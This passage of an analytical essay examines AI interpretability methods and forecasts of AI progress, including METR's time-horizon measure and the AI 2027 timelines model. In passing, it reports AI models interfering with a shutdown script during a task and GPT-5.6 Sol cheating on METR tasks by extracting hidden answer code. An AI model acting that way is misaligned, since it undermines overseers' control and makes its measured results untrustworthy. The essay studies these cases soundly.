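The two methods give identical outputs but use different steps. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate answers are yes in the first method and no in the second. So it seems that looking inside the network should show which method it uses.

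Méloux and colleagues found that many different explanations can fit the same neural network. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that worked perfectly in one tiny network. Each circuit could be read as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving some 45,500 explanations in all. When they instead started from a candidate method and searched for a place in the network that behaved like it, more than one method fitted, and a single method could fit in several places.

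Some of these explanations probably differ only in labelling. If a neuron's value is high for some inputs and low for others, we can take "high" to mean either yes or no, and the step the neuron seems to perform depends on which we choose. Other explanations differ about which neurons perform the computation, and that matters to anyone who wants to repair the network by changing those neurons. Larger networks have even more possible explanations, and nobody can list them all.

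Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either demand stricter tests or stop expecting a unique explanation. The second option is reasonable for predicting or controlling what a network does, because any explanation that works is then good enough. It is less suitable for finding out whether a network reached its answer honestly, since one explanation might imply that it did and another that it did not.

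### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation method should give different results for a trained network and an untrained one. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this in 2025 with sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in a network as a combination of a few features. To find out what a feature means, researchers commonly show a language model some passages that activate the feature and ask for a description. They then score the description by how well it predicts which other passages activate the feature.

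Heap and colleagues applied this method to Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random parameters. The random copies couldn't write a sentence, but their features got scores similar to those of the trained models. Text itself has a lot of structure, and some of it remains after a random network processes it. A feature that activates on the word "Tuesday" is therefore easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

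Features from trained networks may still be meaningful. The random networks' features tended to be simpler and were more often tied to single words. But the usual scores didn't measure this difference, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

In a study from early 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on artificial data, for which they knew the true features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had parts fixed at random:

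| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How easy the features are to describe | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a topic or property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well changing features changes the output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying because it suggests that a successful intervention doesn't always show that researchers have found the network's own features. These results don't directly refute the graph for Dallas, which came from a different method and yielded a specific prediction for each substituted state. But they are a reason to repeat that intervention with a partly random transcoder and see whether it works as well.

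### How much of a network do researchers need to understand?

Many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, translating every parameter into steps that people could follow. Such a translation might reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved away from this goal. The team now chooses a specific AI safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

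The team's own disappointing results had contributed to the change. Earlier in 2025, it had tried two ways of detecting harmful requests from the activity inside a language model. One used the features of a sparse autoencoder. The other used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activity and checks whether it passes a threshold. The probe did better on kinds of requests that weren't in the training data, even though it explains much less about the model.

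Sometimes the team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. In an experiment by other researchers, AI models had to solve maths problems after a warning that the computer might shut down, and some of them interfered with the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while working on the task, and suspected that it was treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. When they changed the instructions to say clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. If a drive for self-preservation had caused the interference, one would expect at least some of it to continue.

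Researchers in this programme judge explanations by their adequacy for a stated purpose, much as Parker judges models, so they have to know the purpose in advance. A probe for harmful requests won't reveal a danger that nobody trained it to detect. Researchers also can't easily build a measurable task for catching an AI system that deceives them, because they have few confirmed examples of such deception to practise on.

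Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal in the same month. He argued that it was still viable, and that understanding how networks work should bring benefits that today's tasks don't measure. He and his colleagues had recently trained small language models in which nearly all the connections between neurons were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it, they could find a circuit that performed the task on its own and explain every step. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability.

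Training sparse networks is close to Rudin's advice to build a model that people can understand instead of explaining one that they can't. A sparse network needs at least a hundred times as much computing as an ordinary, dense one of the same ability. Unless that requirement falls sharply, the largest systems will remain dense, and sparse networks can only serve as surrogates for them. Researchers would then have to show that what they learn from a small sparse network also holds for a large dense one.

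The choice between the two programmes depends partly on how useful an incomplete explanation is. A company that wants to block harmful requests can use a probe with a known error rate and ignore the rest of the network. Someone who wants to certify that a system has no hidden aims can't ignore the rest, because the aims could be in the part that the explanation leaves out. An attribution graph with large error terms is therefore not enough for that certification.

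## Models that forecast AI progress

A model of an AI system can also leave out how the system works and describe only what the system can do. Many forecasts of AI progress use models of this kind. Forecasters give a series of AI systems the same test, turn each system's results into one number, and extend the trend in those numbers into the future.

The best-known measure of AI progress used in forecasts is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in March 2025. To make a forecast, researchers choose test tasks to represent real work, fit a curve relating a system's success to task length, use the curve to find the system's time horizon, and fit a trend line through the horizons of successive systems to predict when a given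 horizon will be reached. A mistake at any step affects the predicted date, though some mistakes matter much more than others.

### METR's method

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and some tasks take a working day or more. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.

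Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. They chose h and β separately for each system to match its results. With natural logarithms, the same equation gives the odds of success as

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

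When t equals h, the odds of success are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, h was 59 minutes and β was about 1. Its odds of success were therefore about 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task and about 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and on the fitted line it doubles every 207 days. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of work, in mid-2029. The 80% interval around that date is only about two years wide, but it doesn't account for a change in the trend or for differences between the tasks and real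 work, which the researchers said cause most of their uncertainty.

METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks as *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on these tasks.

The time in such a figure is how long a person would need for the task, and AI systems are usually several times faster. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), corrected the common misreading that the system can work alone for over five hours, and said that many readers also overstate the precision of the measurements. The chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at the length of a 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at a third of them, failed every time at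 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How well the tasks stand in for work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs depend on knowing a project and the people involved. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A problem rated at ten hours on METR's scale may therefore take an hour for the person whose job an AI would take over. If all horizons are 18 times too long for a particular use, AI systems will reach a given horizon about 4.2 doublings later, or 2.4 years later if each doubling takes 207 days.

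The researchers also rated tasks for "messy" features, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Systems did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. These results support using the trend more than using any single horizon.

METR also found an exponential trend on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for systems from 2024. However, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. The auditors examined 138 problems that AI systems often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading systems had seen some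 of the problems in training. Faulty tests make scores too low and exposure in training makes them too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Problems with benchmarks are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its name claims. About half were meant to measure something abstract, like reasoning, without clearly defining it, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare systems.

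METR's tasks have drawn similar criticism. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the horizons of the leading 2025 systems fell, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its systems' horizons by training them on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

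*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) was METR's next update, and it used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that AI systems did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

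The writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. It argues that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. OpenAI's figures are better evidence about research there than any benchmark is, but they cover only a few months. METR also found, in its work on messy tasks, that harder conditions lower the level of performance without necessarily slowing its growth.

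### The shape of the curve

METR's equation describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why it falls. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reason. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, again in human time. This would happen if long tasks were chains of short ones and any failure ruined the whole. The probability of success would then decay like a radioactive substance:

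p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The equation also implies that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes and the measured one is 15 minutes.

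Ord's equation fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. METR first put the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. METR later found a mistake in its calculations that had made 80% horizons too short, but this doesn't account for the gap. After the correction, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's figure was about 70 minutes.

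Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a second parameter, k, that lets the risk of failure change as a task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Ord's model is the case where k = 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI system, typically about 0.6, so the risk declines as a task goes on. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant rate. With k = 0.6, the 289 minutes imply 44 minutes at 80%, which is closer to 27 but still too high. Ord had already noted that if some kinds of task are harder per minute than others, averaging over them produces the same pattern even when the risk is constant within each kind. A declining risk therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems get more careful as they work.

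The table compares the three curves for a system with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Probability of success | Constant risk | Declining risk (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.3 hours | 4.1 hours | 4 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

The last two curves fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12 here and about 20 in Ord's comparison. These data therefore can't show when AI systems will do hour-long tasks with 99% reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

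Even the 50% horizon depends on the kind of curve fitted to the data. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its results but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. METR's equation makes failure on very easy tasks almost impossible, so the few that the real system failed had made the whole curve flatter, and it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because the system had done very well on a handful of them. Allowing for errors in the human completion times might lower the 12-hour estimate by 25 to 40%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

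METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimated how difficulty changes with task length, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The assumption is a structural error, so better measurements of h and β wouldn't remove it. It has a limited effect on the longer horizons of recent systems, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes, but nobody knows whether it levels off again among tasks of 100 hours.

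### What counts as a success

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the system cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
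| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this assumes that a system that cheated couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the system with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the system was not far ahead of competing systems.

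### The trend line

The last step is to extend the trend line into the future. METR's January figures give three doubling times, depending on how far back the line starts. The table applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, counting from the model's release in late November 2025.

| Line starts in | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Reaches 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
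| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |

After one year, the highest figure is nearly five times the lowest, but the dates are all within 18 months of each other because each extra doubling takes only a few months. For the same reason, an error in the horizon itself has a limited effect on the date. If all the measurements were ten times too high, a month-long horizon would arrive 3.3 doublings later, or about 10 months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues also trusted the slope more than any single horizon, because unusually easy tasks raise every system's results together.

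The slope is also uncertain. When METR replaced its old tasks with the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Most of the AI systems used to estimate the old and new trends were the same, and METR attributes the changes in their horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

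A single new result rarely shows which line is right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and for that date the three lines predicted horizons of 9.4, 7.9 and 6.9 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours seems to favour the fastest line, but its estimate of 7 hours without the public tasks would fit the slowest. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point more generally. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

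The error bands on such forecasts can also mislead. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend line to a working year of 2,000 hours and calculates its error bands by repeatedly drawing random samples of the AI systems. It states that these bands don't include uncertainty about the tasks, and that its dates apply only if the trend continues. Growth that will level off looks exponential at first, and METR points out that early data can't show where that growth would level off.

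### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and become far more capable than people at everything by the end of that year. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the accompanying timelines model.

One of their two methods starts with METR's 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asks when it will be long enough for a "superhuman coder". At first the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In many of their simulations, though, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so that n doublings take

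4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This can never exceed 45, however large n is. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the model at length in June 2025. One of his objections was that with this curve, the starting horizon hardly matters. Suppose the goal is a working year of 2,000 hours, and compare a start of 15 minutes with a start of 15 seconds:

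| Type of growth | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 58 months | 85 months |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter | 34 months | 39 months |

With the accelerating curve, the forecast date would move by only five months even if AI systems were 60 times worse than METR measured. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the 4.5-month and 10% figures, and the 10% was a judgement.

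Titotal also objected that the curve fits the past badly, because it implies that each earlier doubling took longer than the next. METR's horizons rose from 2 seconds to 59 minutes in about six years, but on the curve that rise would take eight. METR compared fits for systems released up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

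Lifland acknowledged and corrected some mistakes that titotal had found, but he still expected growth to be faster than exponential. One reasonable argument for this starts from Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that an AI able to do everything people can might have an infinite horizon, since someone who can run a two-year project may need few new skills to run a four-year one. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point for AI systems to get there. But this argument doesn't establish when the speedup would begin or that 10% is the right amount.

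A new model replaced this one at the end of 2025. It forecasts when AI companies will reach a certain level of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It still used METR's horizons to estimate what level would produce an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that this approach had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people still disagreed strongly about acceleration. So they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method estimates how often the added speed doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the added speed is 0.5.

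*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data and partly because of new judgements. The update added METR's new tasks and three new AI systems, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubled steadily every four months, that cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

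### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It calculated a pace for each quantity. If AI systems took 18 months to make the progress predicted for 12, for example, the pace was 12/18, or 67%. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%.

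The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Although the two forecasters were grading their own work, they chose the method that gave the lower figure. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

On 5 November, METR published its findings from an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They wrote that if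 METR was right, AI was speeding up AI research five months earlier than in the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, during 2027.

The estimate has large gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. METR said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a serious possibility but less than 50% likely.

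The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart had already helped people campaign for a slowdown. Like published forecasts of political violence, these forecasts could therefore help delay what they predict.

### Was AI 2027 a prediction?

*AI 2027* presents a scenario with invented companies and scenes as a "best guess" and gives numbers and dates, whereas the makers of World3 left the scales off their graphs. When progress fell behind the scenario, the forecasters could have defended it as an illustration. Instead, they graded it, said they had worked hard to fill it with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and published how far off those had been.

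But it was a prediction only in a limited sense. Its authors have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were later, which many readers of a story set in 2027 would not have guessed. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% after that or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 75% chance that the event won't happen by the end of that year.

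The details are even less likely to all come true. If a story contains 20 independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The scenario as a whole can therefore only illustrate how events might fit together, but readers can check its individual predictions about revenue, benchmarks or dates. The timelines model supports only the dates, not the story's account of how governments behave.

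### Slower forecasts from experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks panels of experts and superforecasters for their forecasts instead of extending a curve. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on earlier questions about world events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

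These dates are about 20 years later than the AI Futures forecasts, but part of the difference arises because the forecasts concern different events. The institute's definition requires an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder could exist long before such an AI, unless the coder quickly speeds up everything else. Whether it would is one of the main points in dispute.

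The institute has also checked some of its older forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, it asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this an average probability of 2.3%, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. In 2026, the institute said its current experts also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

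One unexpected improvement in AI could affect all four questions, so they are not independent tests. But the errors were large and in the same direction, and other forecasters have made similar ones. One forecaster, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the whole of 2026 on 14 January and within weeks found those for software engineering much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

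This record is a good reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster than the panels predict. It is weaker evidence that 2050 is too late, because that forecast also depends on how much benchmark progress carries over to ordinary work. The panels might still be right that changes in ordinary work will take a long time. To test this, the institute would need to ask its panels to forecast results outside benchmarks that will be known within a year or two, such as how many research projects companies let AI systems finish without help.
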